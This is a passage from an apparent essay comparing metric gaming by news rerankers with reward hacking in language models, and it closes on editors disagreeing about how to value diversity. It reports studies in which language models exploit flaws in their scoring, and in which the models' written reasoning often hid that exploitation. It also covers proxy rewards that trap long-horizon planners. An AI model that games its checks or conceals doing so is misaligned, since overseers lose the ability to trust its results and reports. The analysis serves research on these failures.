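A reranker has far less room to find unexpected solutions than a language model does. It can choose among the 252 possible pages in the rent-cap pool, but it can't add an eleventh article to the pool. Language models write their own text and code, so they can reward hack by exploiting flaws in a test that its developers never considered. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates of this behavior from 0% for two of Anthropic's 2025 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily by reinforcement learning. A sibling model without that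 training had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, treats the comparison as only suggestive because such rates depend on the tasks.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks led all four language models tested to exploit flaws in the scoring. Telling them not to do so delayed and reduced the behaviour but didn't prevent it, and their written reasoning often hid it. A news reranker, by contrast, applies a formula, so an engineer can recalculate every score to find out why an article got its slot.

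*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small error in a reward can be disastrous for a system that plans over a long period. In its example, the proxy gives a reward for reaching an intermediate step that is one-twentieth the size of the final reward. Going on to the real goal means a long wait before the next reward, so the best policy under the proxy is to stay at the intermediate step forever. Diversity metrics also reward a means, since variety on the page is supposed to help readers understand a debate. But an ordinary reranker builds each page without weighing future rewards against present ones, so the result is more relevant to recommenders trained to maximize readers' engagement over months.

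Generative AI could narrow the difference. If publishers use it to produce many versions of an article and keep whichever one the reranker selects, the search is no longer limited to a fixed pool, and rewording would be as easy for publishers as it was for the models that Lee and colleagues studied.

The bigger difference is that in news, people would do much of the gaming. When a model learns to earn diversity points by switching languages, its developers can add a penalty and train it again. Publishers and broadcasters have livelihoods and legal rights, and they sometimes have good arguments. CNews took its dispute over night-time airtime to France's highest administrative court. Economists have studied such relationships for decades, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare an incomplete proxy to an incomplete contract, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts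 are probably a better comparison than machine learning for outside publishers. A contract can also lead to something its author didn't think of, such as a serious article on rent subsidies.

Much of the evidence from language models comes from mathematics, where software can check whether an answer is correct. DIVER could therefore give its diversity reward only to correct solutions. News has no equivalent check. Software can flag an outlet with a poor record, but it can't determine whether an argument about rents is right.

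The most important difference is that people disagree about the value itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume one person with one set of preferences, and they measure every loss against it. An editorial meeting has several. The earlier example gave each position 4 points, but an editor who thinks readers should simply get the best articles might give 0, and one who wants to make room for neglected voices might give 9:

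| Positions on the page | Value at 0 points per position | At 4 points | At 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **40** | 44 | 49 |
| 2 | 39 | 47 | 57 |
| 3 | 36 | **48** | 63 |
| 4 | 30 | 46 | 66 |
| 5 | 22 | 42 | **67** |

One editor thinks the reranker does harm from the first swap, another thinks it goes too far, and the third thinks it succeeds completely, though it maximizes the same metric in each case. Only the middle column, where the metric helps at first and then fails, looks like a Goodhart effect. A better metric would not resolve this, because the editors disagree about what it should measure.

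Language models have this problem too when they answer political questions. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a claim of pluralism has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose preferences count. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues write that no single definition of value can apply to all recommenders, partly because of political pluralism, but that many values are widely shared.

A newsroom could use shared values to separate the two kinds of gap by showing a suspect page to people who want different things from it. Editors who follow the liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical models of democracy would disagree about whether G1, G2, G3, O1 and H1 make a good page on the rent cap, but none is likely to defend replacing O1 with Z.
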